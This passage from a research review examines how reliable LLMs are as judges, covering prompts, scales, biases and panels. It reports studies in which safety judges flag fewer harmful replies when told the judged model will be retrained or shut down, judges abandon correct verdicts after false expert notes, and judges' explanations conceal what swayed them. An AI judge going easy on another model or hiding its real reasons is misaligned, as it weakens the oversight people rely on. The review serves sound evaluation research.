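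When judging whether summaries were consistent with their articles, the models that agreed more with themselves across runs were also more accurate. Llama had a self-agreement alpha of 0.33 and an accuracy of 59.1%, averaged over consistent and inconsistent summaries, while Qwen had an alpha of 0.79 and an accuracy of 79.4%. Three models are too few to establish a general link. Making the models always choose their most likely output removed the variation, but accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.7 points. Haldar and Hockenmaier describe this as a trade-off between consistency and accuracy, but the drops were about the size of the normal differences between runs.

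In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) examined judges' reasons as well as their verdicts. Four models answered yes-or-no questions about 320 computer-written performance reviews and career statements, such as whether a review was under the word limit or had a constructive tone. Each judge answered 90 times, with randomness in its output set as low as possible. On average, it repeated its verdict over 99% of the time.

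The explanations were much less stable. Shergadwala extracted the main evidence from each one, grouped matching explanations and calculated the share in the largest group. When judges checked whether a review stayed within 200 words, that share was only 19%, because they cited different word counts for the same text. It was 35% when they assessed whether a career statement was "action-oriented", and 99% when they only had to find a specific phrase in a review.

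A judge's reasons can vary without being wrong. If a statement contains both "transform" and "lead", a judge could cite either as evidence that it is action-oriented. A text has only one word count, so different counts can't all be right, but they can still support a correct verdict. For example, estimates of 110 and 125 words both put a 120-word review under the limit. Shergadwala measured stability without checking the verdicts against human ratings, so the 99% figure doesn't measure how many were correct. The recommendation is to leave word counts and similar checks to ordinary code, which is stable and accurate.

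### What explains the differences?

Judges may do well on some kinds of content because there is something definite to check. This fits the strong results on summaries, where the judge can compare each claim with the article. It also fits the 20-dataset comparison, where GPT-4o's rank correlation with human judgments was 0.82 on step-by-step solutions to school maths problems and 0.57 on common-sense reasoning.

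But an objective answer only helps if the judge can work it out. GPT-4-turbo was barely better than chance at judging Python functions when it could only read the code, not run the tests that would show whether it worked. The judges grading student answers had a detailed marking scheme and still misapplied it. Judges seem to be more reliable when they can settle the question by comparing the texts in their prompt, without a long calculation or chain of reasoning of their own.

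GPT-4o also tended to agree more with people on datasets where people agreed more with each other. In the results Bavaresco and colleagues report, the rank correlation between the two is about 0.73 across the eight sets of graded scores with a human baseline, and about 0.83 across the six sets of labels with one. Both groups of datasets are small, and part of the relationship may come from the measure itself, because a narrow range of quality would lower both the human and the model figures.

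No judge can match everyone when people disagree, but a model judge can also fail to match people who agree with each other. People agreed perfectly with the combined verdict on which strategy a piece of reasoning used, while GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.42. The second marker of the students' mathematics agreed closely with the first, but the models did not.

There is only weak evidence that a model able to produce a good answer can also recognise one. Current models solve high-school mathematics almost perfectly, according to Mao and colleagues, but they mark it poorly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals in *TASTE* but did no better than chance at choosing between them. In *rTaste* (2026), research agents each proposed five inexpensive experiments based on a recent paper. The four larger models produced about three that met the study's standard, but the agents were worse at judging their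 proposals than at making them.

A judge may still be less reliable on problems it cannot solve. GPT-4-turbo accepted its own Java functions at a rate 41 percentage points above the rate at which they passed the tests. For other models' functions, the gap was 19 to 35 points. A model that misreads a requirement when writing code may misread it the same way when checking the code. Crupi and colleagues found that the extra leniency towards its own work was statistically significant but negligible in size. To test this more directly, researchers could have each judge attempt every problem, then compare how accurately it marks others' answers to the problems it got right and the ones it got wrong.

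## Which parts of a judge prompt matter most?

LLM judges agree more with people when the prompt explains what a good answer looks like and, where possible, supplies the correct answer. The rating scale, the exact wording and a request for reasoning usually matter less, though a badly chosen scale can distort scores on some content. Switching models often changes the verdicts more than rewriting the prompt does.

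### Three lengths of prompt and ten models

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave ten recent models prompts at three levels of detail. The base prompt briefly stated the task and the scale. The short version added fuller instructions and three or four examples. The long version also explained what each score meant and added scoring principles, a step-by-step procedure and more examples.

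In two of the three tasks, the judges rated how positive or how toxic a sentence was. Each task had about 500 sentences. Ten people had rated the sentiment sentences and 15 had rated the toxicity sentences, all on a scale from 1 to 7. The judges used four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100), and the researchers converted all the judges' scores to the 1 to 7 scale.

More detailed prompts raised agreement with the human ratings on toxicity from a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.910 to 0.941, while alpha on sentiment stayed between 0.963 and 0.964. The human raters agreed less with one another about toxicity (0.68) than about sentiment (0.86), so there was more for a detailed prompt to clarify. As in the exam study, comparing the judges with an average of several people makes them look better than they are.

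Part of the improvement on toxicity came from compensating for a poor scale. On the scale from −3 to 3, judges rated sentences 0.31 points too toxic on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think the models interpret 0 as "neutral". Giving a harmless sentence 0 instead of −3 is equivalent to giving it 4 out of 7. Sentiment does have a neutral midpoint, and the same scale caused no particular trouble there.

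The long prompt cut the average size of the toxicity offset from 0.21 to 0.12 points, but only from 0.14 to 0.11 without the −3 to 3 scale. The effect on individual sentences depended less on that scale. Changing the prompt's level of detail altered the mean absolute error by an average of 0.12 points with all four scales and 0.10 without it.

The study can't show which addition helped, because the examples, score descriptions and procedure changed together. The examples may have been especially useful, since they showed the judges how people had scored similar sentences, but that would need a separate test.

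### Stricter but no more accurate

In the third task, the judges checked 600 answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro had given to very difficult questions. They saw each question, the correct answer and Gemini's answer, and were right 96.5% of the time on average. Longer prompts left accuracy on this task almost unchanged but cut the leniency rate, the share of errors in which a judge accepted a wrong answer, from 81.3% to 52.4%.

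That large drop involves few verdicts. A judge with 96.5% accuracy makes about 21 errors on 600 answers. At that error rate, the stricter prompt would reduce wrong acceptances from about 17 to 11 and increase wrong rejections from about 4 to 10. Someone using the judge to keep wrong answers out of a dataset might still want the stricter prompt.

The judges may have become stricter because of the long prompt's instructions rather than its length. Under one of its strict scoring rules, a single critical error makes the whole response false. The judge also had to check the reasoning, in addition to the final answer. A long prompt with lenient rules might have made the judges more lenient.

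The accuracy figure also overstates how well the judges did. The study tested 60 judges, each a different combination of model, prompt and reasoning effort. When at least 90% of them agreed about an answer, the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct, which supplied 553 of the 600 labels. All 60 judges agreed on 429 answers, so they were automatically counted as correct there, even if they all made the same mistake. The researchers labeled only the remaining 47 answers by hand. On those, two judges that differed only in their model disagreed 36.5% of the time.

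Changing the model moved accuracy by 1.2 points on average and the share of lenient errors by 23.2 points, while changing the level of detail moved them by 0.4 and 18.1 points. The model also had the largest effect on the offset for sentiment. For toxicity, the scale mattered more than the model (0.19 against 0.15 points), but only because of the −3 to 3 scale. No model was best throughout. On toxicity, GLM-5.3 ranked first with four of the twelve combinations of prompt and scale and ninth with two others, so a comparison of models using one prompt may not hold for another.

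Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend simple settings, including prompts with little detail. This advice makes sense for sentiment, where the judges already rate much as people do. It is less convincing for toxicity, given their own results, or for open-ended tasks where the prompt needs to specify what a good answer contains.

### Rubrics and reference answers

In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) tested the parts of a judge prompt by removing one at a time, on tasks such as reasoning, tool use and following instructions. The full prompt included a reference answer that would earn the top score and a rubric with a description of each score from 1 to 5. The table gives the correlation between human scores and the average of five scores from the judge.

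| Prompt | GPT-4o, with reasoning | GPT-4o, score only | Llama-3.1-70B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric and reference answer | 0.666 | 0.664 | 0.641 |
| No rubric | 0.591 | 0.570 | 0.555 |
| No reference answer | 0.638 | 0.641 | 0.581 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.422 | 0.346 |

Removing the rubric reduced performance more than removing the reference answer. When GPT-4o gave its reasoning, its performance fell by 0.075 without the rubric, 0.028 without the reference answer, and 0.179 without both. The last drop is well above the sum of the first two, so the rubric and reference answer seem to substitute for each other to some extent, presumably because both describe what a good response contains. Llama's performance fell more than GPT-4o's in every case. Both models are old, and newer ones may depend less on rubrics and reference answers.

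The judge's scores correlated best with human scores when the rubric described only 1 and 5, though the difference from describing all five scores was small. This is convenient because it is often hard to write down what separates a 3 from a 4.

A rubric can also stop a judge from changing its standards between comparisons. Feng and colleagues had judges compare all 15 pairs of six answers to each question, in both orders. They counted how often swapping the order changed a judge's verdict, and how many verdicts would need to change to produce a consistent ranking. For example, a judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no consistent ranking.

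When the judge wrote one rubric per question and used it for every pair, these two measures fell by 16.1% and 11.0%. Feng and colleagues conclude that without a shared rubric, judges apply different criteria to different pairs. But a bad rubric could still make the judge consistently wrong.

Even a clear rubric can leave out conventions that human raters take for granted. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three inexpensive models using rubrics without examples. On essays by learners of English, the models matched the human score on 14% to 30% of ratings, while individual human raters matched the rounded average of the others 51% of the time. On six of seven datasets with graded scores, all three models gave lower average scores than people did.

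Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that unstated rating conventions may be the cause. For example, human raters may make allowances because the writers are still learning. The human raters also had each dataset's original instructions, while the models read the researchers' versions of the rubrics. Including a few essays with their human scores in the prompt might convey such conventions better than adding another paragraph of rules, but this study didn't test that.

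### The same question in other words

A judge's verdict can change when the question is reworded without changing its meaning. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items. In one pair of prompts, the questions were "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", and both allowed only yes or no as an answer.

To allow for ordinary variation between runs, the study measured

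agreement across two wordings − agreement across two identical prompts

For example, Anthropic's Claude Haiku gave 99.8% of summaries the same coherence score when it received an identical prompt twice, but only 79.2% when the wording changed.

Rewording caused an average loss of 18.1 points in judging the coherence of summaries, 5.7 in judging factual statements, 4.5 in choosing the better chatbot reply and 3.4 in choosing the more relevant passage. Bellibatlu and colleagues treated 2 points as the smallest loss that matters in practice. After they allowed for similarities between models from the same company, only the losses for coherence and factual statements were clearly above that threshold.

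These averages leave out judges that gave the same verdict less than 90% of the time on repeats of the same prompt in a task, because such judges can appear insensitive to wording. One version of DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same coherence score 63.0% of the time with identical prompts and 62.8% with reworded ones. Rewording made almost no difference to this judge's consistency, but it was unreliable in both cases.

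Coherence had the largest loss, partly because it used a five-point scale while the other tasks had two options. Grouping the scores into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3) reduced the loss from 18.1 to 7.4 points. Most of the changes on the full scale were small, such as a 3 becoming a 4.

The two prompts in a pair sometimes differ in where they place the text as well as in wording, and nobody independently checked that they ask for exactly the same judgment. The results therefore reflect somewhat more than the choice of synonyms. They also don't show which wording is better, because the measure only compares the same judge's verdicts under the two prompts.

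Detailed instructions may reduce the problem. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, changed prompts slightly by adding typos, line breaks or synonyms. They analysed the scores with item response theory, which exam designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here, the quality of the text takes the place of ability, and each version of the prompt takes the place of a question:

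P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

θ is the quality of the text as estimated from the judge's scores, α is how sharply that version of the prompt separates better texts from worse ones, and βₖ is the quality at which a score of k or more becomes as likely as not. If α is 2, the threshold for a 4 is 0.5 and a text's quality is 1, the chance of a 4 or higher is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 73%.

The researchers used this model to calculate how much a judge's use of the scale varied between versions of the prompt. For GPT-4o judging how natural a dialogue was, the variation fell from 0.28 to 0.10 with more detailed instructions, which met the study's standard for consistency. Most of the other judges also became more consistent on most criteria. There were exceptions; for example, Llama 4 Scout's variation on naturalness rose from 0.33 to 0.44.

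### Choosing a scale

A scale with more points can record finer differences but also gives a judge more ways to be inconsistent. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models rate 150 items on three scales. They measured agreement between the average human score and the average model score with the intraclass correlation coefficient. Unlike an ordinary correlation, the version they used falls when one group consistently scores higher than the other.

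| Content | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Toxicity | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral choices | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Chatbot replies | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The scale from 0 to 5 did best overall and on four of the six kinds of content, while 0 to 10 did worst overall but best on chatbot replies. Each kind of content had only 25 items, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The human raters may also explain part of the result, because they too used all three scales, and the six men agreed with one another less on the scale from 0 to 10 (0.836) than on 0 to 5 (0.904).

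In the sentiment and toxicity study, the average error was about 0.44 points on the 0 to 1 and 0 to 100 scales and 0.51 on the 1 to 7 scale, but this apparent advantage for finer scales may partly come from rounding. Judges using the 1 to 7 scale had to give whole numbers, while the human scores were averages such as 4.4, so even a judge that always chose the nearest whole number could be wrong by up to half a point. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by allowing fractions on every scale.

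Very coarse scales can also lose information. When Choi and colleagues replaced a three-point scale for rating dialogue with a five-point one, the measured reliability of GPT-4o's naturalness scores rose from 0.57 to 0.95. A seven-point scale brought no consistent further gain. This reliability measure reflects how precisely the scores determine a text's estimated quality, not whether people would agree with them.

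A scale from 0 to 5 is therefore a reasonable default for qualities that vary by degree. A yes-or-no verdict is better when the user has to make a yes-or-no decision, since a graded score would need a cutoff.

### Asking for reasoning

When GPT-4o had both a rubric and a reference answer, asking it for an explanation before the score barely changed its correlation with human judgments (0.666 with reasoning and 0.664 without). When it had neither, reasoning raised the correlation from 0.422 to 0.487. Reasoning may help most when the judge has to work out the standard itself.

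In the answer-checking task, where the judges had the correct answer, Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that lowering the models' reasoning effort from medium to low changed accuracy by only 0.1 points on average. But Feng and colleagues found that when OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had to compare answers of similar quality without a reference answer, it contradicted itself less with more reasoning.

Asking for reasoning can also make a judge less consistent. Adding this request to the detailed dialogue prompts reduced GPT-4o's variation on naturalness from 0.10 to 0.01, but increased GPT-4o mini's variation on all five criteria. A short explanation may still help people who review the verdicts, even if it doesn't improve the verdicts themselves.

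### Does a judge rate only the criterion it is given?

A judge that scores an essay's grammar may also be reacting to the quality of its argument. Psychologists call it a halo effect when a general impression influences ratings of separate qualities. The effect is hard to measure because good writers often do well on both, so the scores should be somewhat related even without a halo effect.

In the study of Brazilian exam essays, Sunkavalli estimated how strongly a judge's scores for five writing skills were related after accounting for essay quality and the judge's general strictness. Scoring each skill in a separate call halved this relationship. That is encouraging, but random errors would also weaken the relationship, so the result doesn't prove that the separate scores were more accurate.

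People show halo effects too. When models and two human raters scored the same essays in the same way, no model showed a stronger effect than the more affected of the two raters. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that the models' halo effects were at least as strong as those of trained human raters, but it used different essays and scoring systems for the two groups.

Rao and Callison-Burch also had their judges rate one criterion at a time and then whole rubrics at once. They preferred separate ratings because of earlier evidence of halo effects, but their main conclusions about the judges were the same either way. Separate ratings may therefore matter more when someone needs the individual scores, for example to tell a student what to improve, than when they need only the overall result.

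Judges also did not keep to the stated criterion in two experiments described earlier. In one, their own beliefs affected their ratings of persuasiveness, and in the other, they judged research proposals by a factor that the rubric excluded.

Good agreement with people doesn't rule this out. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, found that simple predictors using only the surface form of answers matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. They propose testing whether a judge changes its verdict when an edit changes the quality being judged, and keeps it when an edit changes only the surface.

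Changing the daily maximum in the paracetamol reply from 8 grams to 4 should raise its accuracy score but not affect its clarity score. Making the tone less friendly should affect neither score.

### Three prompts for the paracetamol reply

These findings can help in writing a prompt for each of the three roles. Nobody has tested these exact prompts, and much of the evidence comes from other kinds of content.

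The moderator's prompt could be:

> You are moderating replies from a health chatbot. Decide whether the reply breaks the rule below. Ignore faults the rule does not cover.
>
> Rule: Do not recommend more than the official maximum dose. For paracetamol, the maximum for a healthy adult is 4 grams in 24 hours.
>
> Violation: "You can take 6 grams a day if the pain is bad."
>
> No violation: "Never take more than 4 grams a day. An overdose can damage your liver."
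>
> Answer VIOLATION or NO VIOLATION.

The opening names the task without calling the judge an expert, since expert titles have rarely improved accuracy. The rule is the most important part, because moderation systems without a shared definition disagree widely about what is harmful. The instruction to ignore other faults stops the judge from treating the policy as a general test of quality. The two examples show that mentioning an overdose is not itself a violation. The evidence that examples help is indirect, since the toxicity study added them together with other details. The two-label answer matches the moderator's decision and makes the verdict less sensitive to small changes in wording. The judge should now label the 8-gram reply a violation.

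The factuality checker's prompt could be:

> You are checking one fact in a chatbot's reply: the maximum amount of paracetamol that a healthy adult can take in 24 hours.
>
> Reference answer: 4 grams.
>
> Answer CORRECT if the reply gives the same amount in any units or wording, INCORRECT if it gives a different amount, or MISSING if it gives none.
>
> Use the reference even if you think it is wrong, but in that case add QUERY after your answer.

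The first line limits the check to a claim that the reference can settle. With the reference answer, the judge doesn't have to rely on memory, which was unreliable in small models on common misconceptions. The definitions accept "4,000 mg" and separate a missing dose from a wrong one. These definitions follow from the task, and the studies above didn't test them separately. The last line is there because some older models overrode references that conflicted with their own answers, and more direct instructions reduced the problem. The QUERY label is an untested addition that would alert a person to a possible mistake in the reference. The prompt has no reasoning step because the judge already has the answer. The judge should mark the 8-gram reply INCORRECT.

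The quality assessor needs a separate prompt for each quality. For clarity, it could be:

> Rate from 0 to 5 how clearly a chatbot's reply to a health question tells the user what to do.
>
> 0: The user could not tell what to take or when.
>
> 5: The user could follow the advice without reading it twice.
>
> Do not lower the score for factual errors, which have a separate score.

Rating one quality per call should reduce halo effects, but it takes more calls. The prompt describes only the ends of the scale because describing the middle scores added little in Yamauchi and colleagues' tests. A 0 to 5 scale gave the best overall agreement with people, although 0 to 10 did better on chatbot replies. The warning about factual errors may not be enough, given how the judges of persuasiveness behaved, so it is worth comparing the clarity scores of the 8-gram reply and a corrected copy.

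The accuracy prompt would include the 4-gram reference and define 0 as advice that could cause serious harm. The 8-gram reply should score close to 5 for clarity and 0 for accuracy. Reporting the two scores separately prevents good writing from making up for the dangerous dose, as it did when a plain average gave the reply 8 out of 10.

If a judge makes mistakes with one of these prompts, an overall agreement figure won't show which line to change. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends counting wrong acceptances and wrong rejections for each line of a checklist. For example, if the factuality checker often rejects "4,000 mg", the instruction about units needs rewriting and the rest of the prompt can stay.

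## Can background information in the prompt sway a judge?

Role descriptions often include extra facts, such as why the text is being evaluated, who wrote it or what an earlier reviewer thought of it. These facts can change a verdict even when the text stays the same. Statements about what the verdict should be have had large effects, even on recent models, while warnings about its consequences have had smaller and less consistent effects. The effects of author and date labels vary widely from judge to judge.

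### One text and one extra sentence

To measure such an effect, researchers give a judge the same texts twice and add a sentence to the prompt the second time. For the paracetamol reply, the sentence might be "A pharmacist wrote this reply." With labels, the shift in percentage points is

100 × (items flagged with the sentence − items flagged without it) / number of items

If a moderator flags 30 of 100 replies without the sentence and 24 with it, the shift is −6 points. This is a net figure, so the moderator could have cleared 16 of the 30 replies and flagged 10 others.

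A good test accounts for verdicts that vary between runs even when the prompt is the same, as Bellibatlu and colleagues did. It also includes a neutral sentence of similar length, in case adding any text affects the verdict. When several models share their opinions, those opinions can change both the answer and its rating. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) measures the two changes separately.

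### Telling the judge what is at stake

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges become more lenient when a bad verdict would harm the model they are judging. They collected 1,520 chatbot replies, including clearly safe, borderline and overtly harmful answers as well as refusals. One borderline reply explained which household chemicals react dangerously but gave no safety advice. Three judges labelled every reply safe or unsafe under four prompts, producing 18,240 verdicts.

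The baseline prompt was only "You are a helpful AI assistant." The other three added that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be permanently shut down, or that high-scoring models would be released to millions of users.

The largest shift on the two safety benchmarks came from a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. On HarmBench, it flagged 33.1% of borderline replies with the baseline prompt, but 23.3% when the prompt mentioned the release to millions of users. Gupta and colleagues had expected that prompt to make judges stricter. It did so on the other benchmark, WildGuard, where the same judge flagged 37.2% of borderline replies, up from 34.9% with the baseline prompt.

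Most shifts were much smaller. Gupta and colleagues report average shifts of 2.2 to 3.5 points towards leniency, depending on the judge and prompt. But the shifts in their appendix's detailed results average only about 1.6 points across the two safety benchmarks (2.7 on HarmBench and 0.5 on WildGuard).

They also count 58 of 72 results as lenient, including those with no change. In the appendix, the judges flagged fewer replies in 46 cases, more in 16 and the same number in 10. Decreases still far outnumber increases, but 30 of the 46 come from HarmBench. On WildGuard, the judges flagged fewer replies in 16 cases and more in 13. The statistical test treats the 72 results as independent, although each baseline is used for three of them.

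Greater leniency wasn't always a mistake, either. When Qwen2.5-72B flagged 7.3% of HarmBench's clearly safe replies instead of 10%, it made fewer false alarms.

The experiment had no neutral sentence for comparison. The added text also described the evaluation as, for example, a "critical safety audit", so something other than the consequences may have changed the verdicts. The DeepSeek-R1 judge ran with some randomness and gave only one verdict per reply and prompt, so part of its shift could be random variation.

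Gupta and colleagues then searched that judge's written reasoning for signs that it had considered the consequences, and reported none in 4,560 verdicts. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning won't reveal this bias. But they searched for keywords such as "retrain" and "decommission", which would miss a phrase like "the model could be taken offline". The count of zero may also mean that the search didn't work as intended, because the list includes "consequence" and "production", words that should appear by chance in thousands of discussions of harmful content.

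### When someone has already given an opinion

The effects are larger when the background information contains a verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune*, the study in which a false expert warning led a judge to reject a correct database migration, tested four judges on about 980 pieces of work by AI agents. The judges could run code, query databases and open files. Each judge assessed the work three times without a note and three times with a note in which a "domain expert" confidently contradicted the judge's original majority verdict.

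Automatic checks determined which verdicts were correct. The note overturned 11% of the correct verdicts from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 24% from Qwen3-235B, 28% from gpt-oss-120b and 38% from Claude Opus 4.7. Looking at the evidence often didn't prevent this. According to a panel of models that compared the runs, the two Claude judges had usually reached the right conclusion before deferring to the expert.

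Another test varied the wording of the note. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received failed pieces of work and a list of seven or nine possible faults, and marked the ones it found. The researchers measured what share of the remaining faults it added after reading a note. For example, if it marked two of seven faults without the note and five with it, it added three of the remaining five, or 60%.

The judge added 46% to 65% of the remaining faults when notes asserted that the work had them, but only 22% to 24% when notes asked it to check for them. Even the notes asking for a check weren't neutral, because they mentioned that a reviewer had flagged the faults. A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as filler text of the same length.

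Confident wording also swayed the judge more. It added 62% of the remaining faults when an automated checker labeled them "definitely" present, and 22% when the label was "possibly". This test used only one judge. It also had no independent record of which faults were present, so some of the additions may have been correct.

An earlier score can have a similar effect. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5. One version of the prompt described the text as a revision and included a random earlier score below the pass mark of 4. Scores fell clearly for seven of the eight judges, by between 0.03 and 0.71 points. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14 with GPT-4.1.

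In a check on one text, GPT-4.1's score fell by about the same amount whether the earlier score was 1 or 3.9. The model may have reacted more to the presence of an earlier score, or to other details in the note, than to the number.

The judges didn't know the scores were random, and giving some weight to a real reviewer's score would be reasonable. Doing so becomes a problem when the judge is supposed to provide an independent check. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on 222 marketing messages that an earlier model had mislabelled. It corrected 22% of the labels when the prompt left them out, but only 11% when the prompt included them.

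### Labels for authors and dates

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested labels that don't state a verdict. Six models chose the better of two texts, using 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of stories. The researchers added a label to each text, then swapped the labels and asked again. If a judge picks the first text 60% of the time when it is labelled 2025 and 30% when it is labelled 1950, the shift is 30 percentage points towards the newer date.

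GPT-4o's shift on factual explanations was exactly that size. On stories, Claude 3 Haiku moved 71 points towards the newer date, and Qwen3-235B moved 74 points towards the author labelled "educated". Labels for gender and ethnicity moved verdicts by at most 8 points in either direction.

The judges rarely mentioned the labels when explaining their choices, doing so on average in 10% of explanations for factual answers and 2% for stories. The prompt asked for only a brief reason, so leaving out the label doesn't show that a judge was hiding anything. But someone who relied on the explanations would miss most of the labels' influence.

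*The human-authorship halo* (2025), a study of literary style, found that labelling a text as human-written made human raters 13.7 percentage points more likely to choose it. AI judges showed the same kind of bias.

The six judges are now old, and newer ones may react less strongly, although the tests differ. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) gave GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon four documents under different filenames, such as "Document_from_Claude". Naming an AI model in the filename changed the average score by −0.09, +0.12 and −0.20 points out of 10, respectively, compared with a neutral or human filename.

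These averages hide larger shifts on individual documents. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored an article about chess 0.77 points higher when the filename named a rival model than when it named no author, but it scored a teaching assignment 0.11 points lower. The cause is hard to identify because a real model's name also carries a reputation. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) makes the same criticism of earlier studies that tried to measure whether judges favour their own work.

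### When a speaker becomes "Me"

Background information can also be a single word. In *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, Farzi, Dietz and Carton took discussions between Wikipedia editors that ended in a personal attack and replaced one speaker's username with "Me", leaving the messages unchanged. Rewording a factual question as a question about a speaker also changes verdicts, but this experiment kept the question the same.

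Four models answered three questions about each discussion. The table shows how often they detected the attack or named the attacker:

| Question | Usernames only | Attacker is "Me" | Another speaker is "Me" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it end in a personal attack? | 75.8% | 75.0% | 76.3% |
| Who made the attack? | 78.5% | 72.0% | 78.5% |
| Whose behaviour was more problematic? | 66.7% | 58.5% | 70.5% |

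The word "Me" had almost no effect on whether the judges saw an attack, but it made them less likely to name the person responsible. On the question about blame, the last two columns differed by 12 points, and by 16.5 when the researchers removed the attack from the discussion. Changing a name shouldn't change who was more at fault, even though the question has no definite right answer because the other speaker may have provoked the attack.

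The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. When the attacker became "Me", Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in naming the attacker fell from 76.2% to 52.1%, while GPT-4.1 mini's hardly changed (86.2% to 87.0%).

Labeling a speaker other than the attacker "Me" sometimes seemed to improve accuracy, but probably only because the judge avoided blaming "Me". In a discussion between two people, that leaves the attacker as the only choice. Accuracy in naming the attacker rose by 13.1 points with two speakers, but the gain disappeared with six.

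Farzi and colleagues suggest that models side with the narrator because they are trained to please users. That is plausible, since "Me" implies that the user took part in the argument. But "Me" was also one of the answer options, and a model could have taken the word to mean itself.

### Which content is most affected?

We might expect background information to matter most when the text leaves room for doubt. The evidence for this is mixed:

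| Background information | Smaller effect | Larger effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences for the judged model | Overtly harmful replies: 1.5 points fewer flagged | Borderline replies: 3.6 points fewer flagged | Gupta and colleagues |
| Human or AI author, GPT-4o | Factual explanations: 6 points | Stories: 16 points | Marioriyad and colleagues |
| New or old date, GPT-4o | Stories: 16 points | Factual explanations: 30 points | Marioriyad and colleagues |
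| Low earlier score | Code reviews: 0.05 points out of 5 | Factual answers: 0.34 points out of 5 | Kapetanovic and colleagues |
| False expert note | Web research: 21% of correct verdicts overturned | Database tasks: 48% overturned | *Grounded but Not Immune* |

The first two rows fit the expectation, as does the large effect of "Me" on blame. Across all their labels, Marioriyad and colleagues also found a larger average shift on stories (23%) than on factual explanations (18%). But dates affected at least five of the six judges more on factual explanations, perhaps because an explanation from 1950 is more likely to be out of date than a story.

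The last two rows are harder to explain. A low earlier score affected judgments of factual answers slightly more than judgments of stories, although factual answers leave less room for opinion. False notes overturned more correct verdicts on database tasks than on web research, even though a query can settle whether a database task succeeded. The pattern also depends on the judge. On software repairs with tests, the false note overturned 3% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts and 36% of gpt-oss-120b's. Having something definite to check therefore doesn't reliably protect a judge from a false statement about the result.

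### What belongs in the prompt?

Background information should generally sway a judge only if it would change the correct verdict. If a parent is asking about paracetamol for a small child, 4 grams a day is far too much, so the judge needs to know the patient's age. The date of a medical reply may matter if the official advice has changed. Whether the dose is safe doesn't depend on a previous reviewer's opinion or on what happens to the chatbot that suggested it.

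An earlier opinion can still be useful evidence. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 corrected 81 wrong verdicts and reversed 78 right ones when given notes that contradicted it, so its accuracy barely changed. In one case, the note prompted it to find an archived web page that proved the agent wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 did much worse, correcting 150 verdicts but making 287 new errors.

Telling the judge to ignore earlier opinions can also make it less likely to correct its mistakes. When warned to reach its own conclusion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned 5% of its correct verdicts, down from 18%, but it also corrected only 12% of its wrong ones, down from 30%. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that a similar warning protected GPT-4.1's accuracy on marketing messages. The warning didn't help when the model scored a summary. The earlier score lowered the model's score by 0.43 points without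 the warning and 0.46 with it.

It is safer to leave out an opinion that the judge doesn't need. If the opinion points to something worth checking, the prompt can ask for the check without revealing the opinion. For example, it can say "Compare the reply's daily maximum with 4 grams" instead of "A pharmacist found a dangerous dose in this reply." The first version gives the judge the fact it needs without suggesting a verdict, as the second does.

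## Do panels of judges with different roles do better than one judge?

Some evaluation systems use a panel of several judges with different roles, who score the same text and often discuss it. In small early tests, such panels agreed with people more than a single judge did. But in a larger and better controlled test, a panel with a strict and a lenient judge did worse than one judge with neither role. Panels seem to help when their judges make different mistakes, but giving judges different roles doesn't guarantee that they will.

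### Why a panel might help

A pharmacist reading the paracetamol reply would probably check the dose, while a patient might notice whether the instructions are easy to follow. A panel is meant to combine both readings. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of judges that gather evidence before giving a verdict, describes how several judges can reduce one judge's bias by dividing up the criteria, raising objections and pooling independent assessments.

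Pooling verdicts can improve accuracy when judges make different mistakes. Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. A majority vote is then right 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4% of the time. If all three always make the same mistakes, the vote is right 70% of the time, no better than one judge. Averaging scores has the same limit, because random errors partly cancel but an offset that all the judges share remains.

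### Hand-written roles and stakeholder roles

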